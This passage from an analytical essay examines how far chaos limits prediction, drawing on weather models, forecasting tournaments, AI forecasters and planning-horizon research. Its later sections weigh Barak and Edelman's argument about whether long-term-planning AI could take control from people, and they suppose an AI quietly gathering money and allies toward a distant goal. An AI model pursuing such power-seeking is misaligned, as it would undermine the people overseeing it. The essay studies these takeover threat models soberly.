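Newer weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Vonich and Hakim used one, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test whether useful forecasts could extend further ahead. For 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, they calculated how small changes to the recorded state of the atmosphere would affect the forecast's error. They then adjusted the starting state repeatedly to make the forecast match what had happened. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 cases they extended the adjustment to 32-day forecasts, which remained useful for 27.5 days.

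The changes were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather may be predictable about twice as far ahead as most meteorologists believe, if forecasters start from the right conditions.

However, they could find those conditions only because they knew how the weather had turned out, and they have no method for finding them in advance. Some of the changes also seem to correct faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the data. When they gave the same starting conditions to another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. To adjust forecasts over more than 14 days, they had to make changes too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and no network of weather instruments is anywhere near that accurate.

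A further objection is that GraphCast may be less sensitive to small errors than the atmosphere is. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Its errors double about once a day even when they are extremely small, and GraphCast behaves similarly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four more recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales in them, but that the models still do not capture the rapid early growth well. If the real atmosphere magnifies tiny errors much faster than GraphCast does, a perfect starting point for GraphCast may not help anyone forecast real weather.

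Vonich and Hakim point out that they compared their forecasts with the real weather, not with another run of the model. They suggest that errors at small scales may have little effect on large scales. If so, models can leave out the rapid growth of small-scale errors without losing anything important.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors grow slowly in these models because the data they learn from leave out small, fast processes. The researchers tested this in a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but their errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. Models trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

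Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. Part of the difference may be that the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add error. But both experiments suggest that a model can forecast large-scale weather better if it learns the average effect of small processes and ignores their details.

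GraphCast's simulated atmosphere is therefore probably smoother than the real one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 27.5 days reflects the predictability of real weather and how much reflects the model. The two-week limit looks less certain than it did, but nobody has yet forecast individual weather systems a month ahead without using later observations.

### Why averages can be predictable

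Forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead if they give up on details. They run the same model many times from slightly different starting states and average the results, which cancels out many random errors. These averages have some skill up to about 23 days ahead. Beyond that, forecasters can still rely on the climate. London will almost certainly be warmer next July than in the January before it, because the Earth's tilt determines the seasons, but nobody knows whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

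A slight variation on the rule from the conference paper shows how this works:

x_t = x_(t−1)² − 2

Errors double at each step on average, so an error of one part in ten billion ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. Yet for almost every starting value between −2 and 2, x spends a third of its time below −1, a third between −1 and 1, and a third above 1. A small error changes the order in which x visits these ranges but not how often it visits them. Anyone can estimate these frequencies by watching for long enough, and measuring the starting value more precisely does not improve the estimates. Long-run averages can therefore still be predicted after forecasts of individual steps fail, but a superintelligence may gain little from them that people can't.

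Averages are not always so reliable. Heninger and Johnson explain that frequencies can change unpredictably over time, or a system can settle into one of several patterns depending on how it started, so the past may be a poor guide even to what is typical. They think a superintelligence might discover regularities that people have missed, but could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

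Some important quantities never settle into stable frequencies. Barak and Edelman also appeal to chaos when they doubt the value of long-term planning, but a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that their argument works only for systems that stay within fixed bounds. In many such systems, the effects of the starting state eventually disappear. Technology and wealth, however, have kept growing over long periods and are still far from any physical limit. After fifty years, an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is 4.4 times its original size, while one that grows by 2 per cent is 2.7 times its original size. Predicting which will be ahead doesn't require forecasting individual recessions, and an early advantage can grow instead of fading.

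Barak replied that a simple rule predicts this kind of trend quite well, and that the rest is mostly noise. The reader is right that chaos doesn't make everything about the distant future unpredictable. But if people can extend a trend line as well as a machine can, the machine has no great advantage in predicting steady growth. It would have a great advantage only if it could work out what changes the trend.

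### How close people are to the limit

Even a firm limit on prediction would do little to keep AI near human level if people are far below that limit. One reader on LessWrong complained that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* confuses the claim that a superintelligence could not know everything with the claim that it could not be much better than people. The reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times as fast as normal. Such an AI would be no more omniscient than we are but far more capable than humanity.

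Sotala makes a similar point about prediction. Weather forecasting once depended mostly on guesswork and intuition, and it became reliable only when forecasters learned from meteorology what to measure and how to interpret it. Anyone who judged the limits of forecasting by the skill of early forecasters would have set them much too low. In subjects they understand less well than the weather, people today may likewise mistake uncertainty that is hard to reduce for uncertainty that can't be reduced.

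Sotala has not shown that a large gap exists in any particular subject, but those who argue that chaos sets a ceiling near the human level need to show that the gap is small. They have reasonable evidence for weather, because meteorologists know how fast errors grow and have spent decades estimating the limit. Heninger admits that it is much harder to prove that messier systems, such as markets, are chaotic at all. Without an estimate of λ or of the smallest possible error, no one can use the horizon formula to calculate how much further ahead a machine could predict than people can.

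## How far ahead human affairs can be forecast

The only way to find out how far ahead people can predict politics and the economy is to collect forecasts, wait, and see how much less accurate they are the further ahead they reach. The answer depends on what is being predicted. For example, we can predict that France will have a president in ten years, but not who it will be.

### Scoring a forecast

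Forecasters usually give probabilities, which a single event can rarely prove right or wrong. Researchers therefore use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives a government a 70 per cent chance of falling this year and it falls, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it survives, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles all these figures.

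Forecasters get the best average score by reporting their honest estimates. If governments in this position fall 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 per cent averages 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90 per cent averages a worse 0.25. If no attainable information could improve on the 70 per cent forecast, 0.21 is the best possible average, and all of that error is irreducible uncertainty. In practice nobody knows the true probability, because each historical situation happens only once.

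An easier test is whether forecasters do better than the long-run average. If an event happens in 12 per cent of cases, someone who always forecasts 12 per cent gets a Brier score of about 0.106. Forecasters who score lower than that are still within the predictability horizon for that kind of event. Those who don't may have reached the horizon, or they may be bad at forecasting.

### Experts and superforecasters

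The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts beat chance, but struggled to outperform experts from other fields, or a simple rule that events would go on happening as often as before. They say that many readers exaggerated when they took the book to show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts' accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead, faster on some subjects than on others.

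The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that long-term political forecasting is impossible. In a passage that Sotala quotes, they argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can know how. Tetlock's results fit this view, but they would look much the same if the future were fairly predictable and experts were poor at predicting it. Sotala points out that people become good at a task only if they learn how well they did, and intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right.

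A later competition showed that some people are much better at forecasting than others. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea (*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers worldwide and each year put the most accurate 2 per cent or so, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Karvetski (2021) reports in *Superforecasters* that they were over 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If the superforecasters had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers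 and colleagues, 2015) reports that this did not happen in either of two successive years.

The superforecasters could also predict events further ahead. Sotala, citing a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), citing Mellers and colleagues, reports a larger difference, with superforecasters able to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as the others could at 60.

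These comparisons show that more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. If the ordinary participants' errors at 100 days had come entirely from the world's unpredictability, nobody could have done better at 300 days, when more could still happen. Much of their error must therefore have been avoidable. The comparisons don't show how much of the superforecasters' error was also avoidable.

Karvetski's analysis of later forecasts suggests that the avoidable error came from inconsistent judgement and overconfidence. He compared superforecasters with users of a public forecasting website on 108 questions about subjects such as elections, economic policy and COVID-19, matching forecasts made on the same question on the same day. On the doubled Brier scale, the superforecasters' average error was 0.166 and the public's was 0.259. The public's forecasts for the same question and day varied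 about twice as much as the superforecasters'. The public were also overconfident, since outcomes to which they gave almost no chance happened 6.5 per cent of the time. Combining the public's forecasts cancelled out many individual mistakes and cut the error to 0.195, still worse than a typical superforecaster working alone.

The public's forecasts 30 days ahead were less accurate than superforecasters' forecasts at any point up to 300 days ahead. Karvetski wrote this paper for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services, but its findings agree with the tournament results. Both cover fairly short periods. Questions in the IARPA tournament typically resolved within a year, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, and Karvetski's questions stayed open for 214 days on average.

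### Forecasts over decades

Good records of longer forecasts are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old predictions are too vague to score. Tetlock had collected some precise ones. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked 47 people, many of them specialists, to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could finally score all the answers. The table gives average Brier scores on the ordinary scale.

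| Subject | Years ahead | Always forecasting the average rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The average rate is a demanding standard because Tetlock and colleagues calculated the frequencies behind it afterwards, and nobody could have known them in advance. After 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts still had about half the error of the average rate. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and by 25 years both groups had lost most of their advantage over the average rate.

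Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also measured how well people could distinguish countries that acquired nuclear weapons from those that didn't. In random pairs of forecasts, one about each kind of country, specialists gave the higher probability to the country that went nuclear 97 per cent of the time, even 25 years ahead. The figure was 89 per cent for the other participants, and about 75 per cent in both groups for border changes. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that nuclear weapons are easier to forecast because a country needs a few well-defined things to build them, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

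These results cast doubt on the idea that nothing in politics is predictable beyond a few years, but they rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period, and India was an obvious candidate because it had already exploded a device in 1974. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, and they admit that they asked easy questions in a quiet period of history. They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years in advance.

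One rare event, a nuclear war, could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the others put it at 13 per cent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues note that we can never know whether the true risk each year was 5 per cent or a billion times smaller.

### Two searches for a limit

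Forecasting competitions show that some people can forecast better than others, but not how accurate forecasts could be. Two studies looked for a limit on accuracy by giving statistical models far more data than forecasters usually have.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well.

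Because 160 teams with different methods all did badly, more sophisticated analysis of the same data would probably not have helped much. More detailed data from more families might have, since two children with identical survey answers can have different teachers, friends and talents that the survey did not record, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning from so many variables. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported on interviews with 40 of the families and argued that many life outcomes would stay hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms. They may be right, but the competition showed only that these data were little help in predicting the next six years of a child's life, not how much of the difficulty came from missing data and how much from irreducible uncertainty.

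In 2016, Travis Martin and colleagues studied how well they could predict how widely links spread on Twitter. They knew a great deal about each post's content, its author and how far the author's earlier posts had spread, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network in which they knew everything about the posts and the connections between users. Predictions could be much better there, but only if the posts were all alike and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small differences in appeal, or small errors in estimating it, reduced accuracy to roughly the level found on the real Twitter.

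Some of the shortfall on Twitter therefore comes from missing knowledge, since nobody can measure a post's appeal exactly before people see it. The rest comes from luck, such as whether a post reaches a user with many followers early on. This is better evidence of a limit than the Fragile Families Challenge. But the simulation treats each user's decision to share as random. A forecaster who knew the users well could predict some of those decisions, so the exact limit depends on how much a forecaster could realistically find out.

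### AI against the best human forecasters

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They do not specify how much to allow for poor calibration, such as overconfidence. Superforecasters are a suitable comparison because they are better calibrated than most people. Recent results bear on the prediction.

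The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions cover only events that have not happened yet, so no AI system can have seen the answers. Some questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often require judgement about a one-off event. A program generates the others from databases, such as those of share prices or armed conflicts. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that language models did worse than superforecasters. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on the questions from prediction platforms, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of 80 per cent would get roughly the first score, and one who always gave it 76 per cent would get roughly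 the second.

By July the gap had almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between them about 41 per cent of the time. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with superiority.

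Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while AI systems keep improving. The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute admits becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Forecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one might reach the human score by luck.

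Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but much of their scores may still come from the market price. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room for improvement, though detecting a small advantage over the market might take far more questions.

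Some traders seem to find errors in market prices. One of the developers behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among many traders a few will do extremely well by luck.

AI systems have also competed with people on the same questions at the same time. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the platform's seasonal competition, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the size of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether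 an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Hindustan Times reports the places but not the scores, so the size of the margin is unclear. It also notes that entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Having three AI systems in the top five may be less impressive than it sounds, since systems built on similar language models are likely to be right or wrong together. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that an AI from Preseen had already come third in the spring. The author, who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

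Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed yet. AI has caught up with the best people on ForecastBench, but nobody has shown that it is meaningfully better, least of all on elections and similar events specifically. Their prediction was also about teams of people using simple automated tools, and top forecasters now use AI for research. But AI went from clearly worse to roughly equal in about two years, and ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup give little reason to expect it to stop there. If AI scores level off close to those of superforecasters and markets, that would support the idea of a limit near human performance, whereas continued improvement would show that superforecasters were not at the limit.

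### Seeing further or reacting faster

Even a clear victory would not show that AI can forecast further ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list, but a system can appear there about ten days after submitting its first forecasts, compared with 50 days for the main list. A system that first entered in the spring of 2026 could not yet have a record on forecasts made 300 days ahead, let alone ten years.

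Over such short periods, an AI can win by finding and reading information faster. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another, and estimates that an AI can do a week's human research in half an hour. The Metaculus Cup rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so noticing news early improves their scores. If Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed hardly matters in forecasting, they underestimated this advantage. But finding today's news sooner doesn't mean that an AI knows more about next year.

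To tell the two apart, researchers would have to break down AI scores by the time left until the answer is known, as Karvetski did for people. If AI forecasts made 300 days ahead were as accurate as superforecasters' forecasts made 100 days ahead, AI would have extended the horizon. If AI were better only in the last few weeks, it would mainly have processed the news faster. The July announcement and Hindustan Times' account of the cup give only overall results, which fit either explanation.

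Forecasts over several years are harder to test because capable AI forecasters are so new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage there, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously. One shortcut is to give a model only information from before some past date and ask it what happened next. This works only for machines, because people cannot forget what they know. However, the model may have learned the outcome in training, or a web search may reveal it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, argues that studies claiming parity with superforecasters have not ruled out this kind of leakage or statistical noise. ForecastBench avoids the leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet, but researchers must then wait for the outcomes. A fair 25-year test on past events would need a capable model trained on nothing written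 in the last 25 years.

Most of these tests also measure forecasts of what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen after each possible decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts the author consulted thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

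## What limited foresight does to plans and to a better planner's advantage

Foresight helps a planner partly by revealing events that would ruin the plan. In a simple model, each month brings a risk q of an event that makes the plan useless. The plan then has a (1 − q)^n chance of surviving for n months and lasts 1/q months on average, which is 20 months if q is 5 per cent. If irreducible uncertainty accounts for four of those five percentage points, even a planner who foresees everything that anyone could foresee can remove only one point of risk, which raises the average to 25 months.

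| Monthly risk | Average life of the plan | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 months | 4.6 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 25 months | 8.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 100 months | 55 per cent |

The last row shows what the same foresight would achieve if only one of the five points of risk were impossible to foresee. The value of foresight therefore depends mainly on how much of the risk nobody can foresee, and that share is unknown for most business and political plans. Even a small reduction in risk matters for long plans. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 4 adds only five months to how long a plan lasts on average, but nearly doubles its chance of lasting five years.

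In the model, every such event ends the plan, but people often repair their plans. A planner who could repair the plan after four out of five of these events would lose it in 1 per cent of months. The plan would then last 100 months on average, even with no foresight.

### Planning less far ahead

Looking further ahead can even make a plan worse if the planner has an inaccurate picture of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained why. They studied an agent that moves between a number of states, receives a reward after each action and has to estimate from limited experience where its actions lead. It then works out a policy, which is a rule giving the action to take in every state, as though its estimates were correct. In doing so, it multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. This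 sets its planning horizon at about

H = 1/(1 − γ)

steps. If γ is 0.5 the agent looks about two steps ahead, and if γ is 0.99 it looks about a hundred steps ahead. Its success depends on the rewards it collects over a longer period, H*, which it cannot change.

An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't need to know where its actions lead, so only one policy can seem best to it. For a far-sighted agent, the best policy depends on where the actions lead, and with ten states and two possible actions in each, at least 256 policies could turn out to be best. If the agent has little data, it may overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks better than it is because of chance errors in the agent's estimates.

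Jiang and colleagues proved that the agent's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is very likely to be at most

R(H* − H) + cRH²/√n

In this simplified version of their formula, R is the largest reward available in one step, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and c is a number that rises slowly with H. The first part is the loss from being short-sighted, and the second is the loss from trusting an inaccurate model. Doubling the horizon makes the second part at least four times as large. If c were constant, the total would be smallest when H is √n/(2c), so the agent would need four times as much experience to justify looking twice as far ahead.

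They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions. In each world the agent learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of random moves and then planned with different values of γ. Rewards counted over about a hundred steps, but on average the agent did best when it looked only two or three steps ahead. More data lengthened the best horizon in almost every world. A shortage of computing power cannot explain the result, because the worlds were small enough for perfect planning. These random worlds probably exaggerate the advantage of short horizons, because a few moves wipe out most of the effects of an earlier choice.

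Limited computation has a similar effect. A second test used RockSample, a standard task in which a robot searches a map for valuable rocks. The agent knew the rules of its world but could not examine every possibility, so it estimated the value of each move by simulating possible futures. Whether it ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, it did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

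Recent AI planners face the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that learns a model of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and makes a new plan after every step. It worked best looking 6 to 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead made planning take three to five times as long and, on three of the four tasks, lowered the score by 9 to 86 per cent compared with the usual setting of 6. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that varies how far ahead it looks, planning further in situations where its model is accurate. It learned more efficiently than the standard methods.

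The short horizons in these experiments come from too little data or computation, and both can increase. An AI that understood the world better could therefore usefully plan further ahead than people do, until irreducible uncertainty became the main source of error.

### Correcting errors as they appear

Steering a system is usually much easier than predicting where it will go if left alone. An error that doubles every day will be about a thousand times larger after ten days if nobody corrects it. Someone who measures and corrects it every morning faces only one day's growth at a time, however long the plan lasts. In the same way, a sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next week's winds by correcting course along the way.

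*Prediction*, by the economists Millner and Heyen (2021), examines how far short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones. In its model, a decision-maker gets a higher payoff the more closely its choices match changing conditions, and it receives updated forecasts every period. Changing course lowers the payoff, and one large change lowers it more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Long-range forecasts help because they give the decision-maker time to change gradually. But short-range accuracy can still be much more valuable, even when changing course lowers the payoff a lot and the distant future is very uncertain.

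This applies to people who can keep adjusting. The American Economic Association's summary of the paper contrasts them with a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. Replanning is much less useful for decisions like the farmer's, and some very important decisions are similar, such as whether to launch an invasion.

Small corrections can even stabilise a chaotic system, as Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, but the slightest disturbance makes it leave them. The method is to wait until the system happens to pass close to a suitable path, then push it onto that path by slightly changing one of its settings.

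The rule x_t = x_(t−1)² − 2, whose individual steps soon become unpredictable, shows how little effort this can take. If x is exactly −1 it stays there for ever, because (−1)² − 2 is −1. If it is a small distance e away, the next value is

(−1 + e)² − 2 = −1 − 2e + e²

so the error has roughly doubled and changed sign. A controller can cancel the doubling by replacing the constant 2 with 2 − 2e for that step, which leaves an error of only e². If x is −0.99, for example, changing the constant from 2 to 1.98 brings the next value to −0.9999. After that, even smaller changes keep x close to −1. The controller never looks more than one step ahead, yet anyone can now predict x far into the future.

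The disadvantage is the wait. If the controller can change the constant by at most 0.02, it has to wait until x comes within 0.01 of −1, which takes more than 500 steps on average. With changes ten times as large, the wait is about 50 steps. Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their own example. When they added small random disturbances, the system stayed near the chosen path most of the time, but occasionally a disturbance knocked it away and it wandered chaotically until it came close again. If this happens often, the method is useless. Within months of their paper, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two repeating paths at will.

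Ott and colleagues' method requires a system that keeps returning to nearly the same states, and a controller who can observe and adjust it before errors grow too large. Societies do not reliably return to earlier states, and many people are trying to steer them in different directions. So although the result is good evidence that unpredictable systems can be controllable, it offers little support for the idea that anyone could steer politics this way.

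Another way to deal with chaos is to avoid it. Heninger calculated that nobody could predict a pinball for more than about a dozen bounces, but he points out that professional players don't try to. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Each shot starts from nearly the same position, so errors don't build up from one shot to the next. Heninger concludes that chaos limits a player's skill, because a good player has to rely on the predictable parts of the table. His critics reply that players want to score points, and that a limit on predicting bounces puts no similar limit on the score. They are right about pinball, but a player who had to hit a particular disk on the fifteenth bounce could not avoid the chaos this way, and some goals outside pinball may be like that.

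Some steps are worth taking in almost any future. Suppose a company doesn't know which of two products customers will want and thinks them equally likely. A factory that makes only one of them costs £10 million. It brings in £16 million if customers want that product and nothing if they don't, so on average it loses £2 million. A factory that can make either product costs £12 million and earns a profit of £4 million either way. A company that knew what customers would want could build the cheaper factory and make £6 million. By building the flexible factory, the company gets two-thirds of the profit it could make with perfect foresight.

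An AI with a distant goal could spend years acquiring money and allies without knowing how it would eventually use them. People can do the same, since it takes no special foresight to see that money will be useful. The AI's advantage would therefore depend on how good it was at making money or winning allies.

### People with AI tools against an AI planner

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that AI will have its greatest advantage in short-term work. They are responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could take control from people. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and that somebody may build an AI that plans for years. But they doubt that AI will need long-term goals to be powerful in the fields that matter. If AI with short-term goals is just as useful there, people can use it to match an AI that plans for years.

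A goal is short-term here if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is short-term even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before construction. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can be confident that it works until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman expect superior intelligence to matter less as goals become more distant, because even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb when looking far enough ahead. They cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters should focus on moderately difficult questions, since simple rules can answer the easiest and nobody can answer the hardest.

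Long-term strategies are also hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose an AI receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a chance q of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward with probability (1 − q)^H, the same formula that gives a plan's chance of surviving H steps. If q is 5 per cent, the AI succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts at a 20-step task but only 0.6 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task, so it rarely finds out what works. Nor can a company rerun last year with a different strategy, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.

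Barak and Edelman doubt that this kind of training would produce long-term goals by accident. A language model trained to predict the next word could in principle raise its total score by writing "blah" repeatedly, because after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this. Its training rewarded each prediction separately, so it never gained from making a bad prediction now to get easier ones later. They also think developers might be able to take a system with long-term goals and extract the parts that are good at short-term work.

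Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument with two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other all AI. The first company's AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and justify its recommendations in terms that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss would gain market share. The second company's AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and succeeds only if the company sticks to it for years. Barak and Edelman compare this strategy to a chess program's decision to give up its queen after examining a huge number of possible replies. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where unexpected events would upset a long sequence of moves. They also doubt that a board of directors would trust such a strategy blindly. They conclude that an AI engineer would be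 much more useful than an AI chief executive.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also argue from data that Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues published on Swedish men. The data include the men's scores on cognitive tests they took when called up for military service.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
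| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the heads of large firms have lower intelligence scores than doctors and earn three times as much. They admit that companies might do better with more intelligent leaders, but find this implausible given how much companies pay for the leaders they have.

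The data are much weaker evidence than they seem. The army marked the tests on a scale from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The top mark is only two standard deviations above the mean, so no group could have averaged three standard deviations above it.

An average of 0.85 could also arise if leadership depended on many qualities. Suppose success depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits, one of which was intelligence. The most successful 0.1 per cent of people would then average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though each of them would have done better with more of it. Doctors may also score highly because medical schools select students largely by academic results, whereas boards and voters do not choose leaders that way.

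Most importantly, the data compare people only with other people. They don't show how well a mind far outside the human range would run a company, or how much it would gain from other advantages of machines, such as the ability to copy itself. Sorting occupations by how far ahead people in them plan is also questionable. One reader of the essay pointed out that Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, succeeded only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many executives, meanwhile, think mainly about the next quarter.

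### Small advantages and short-term skills

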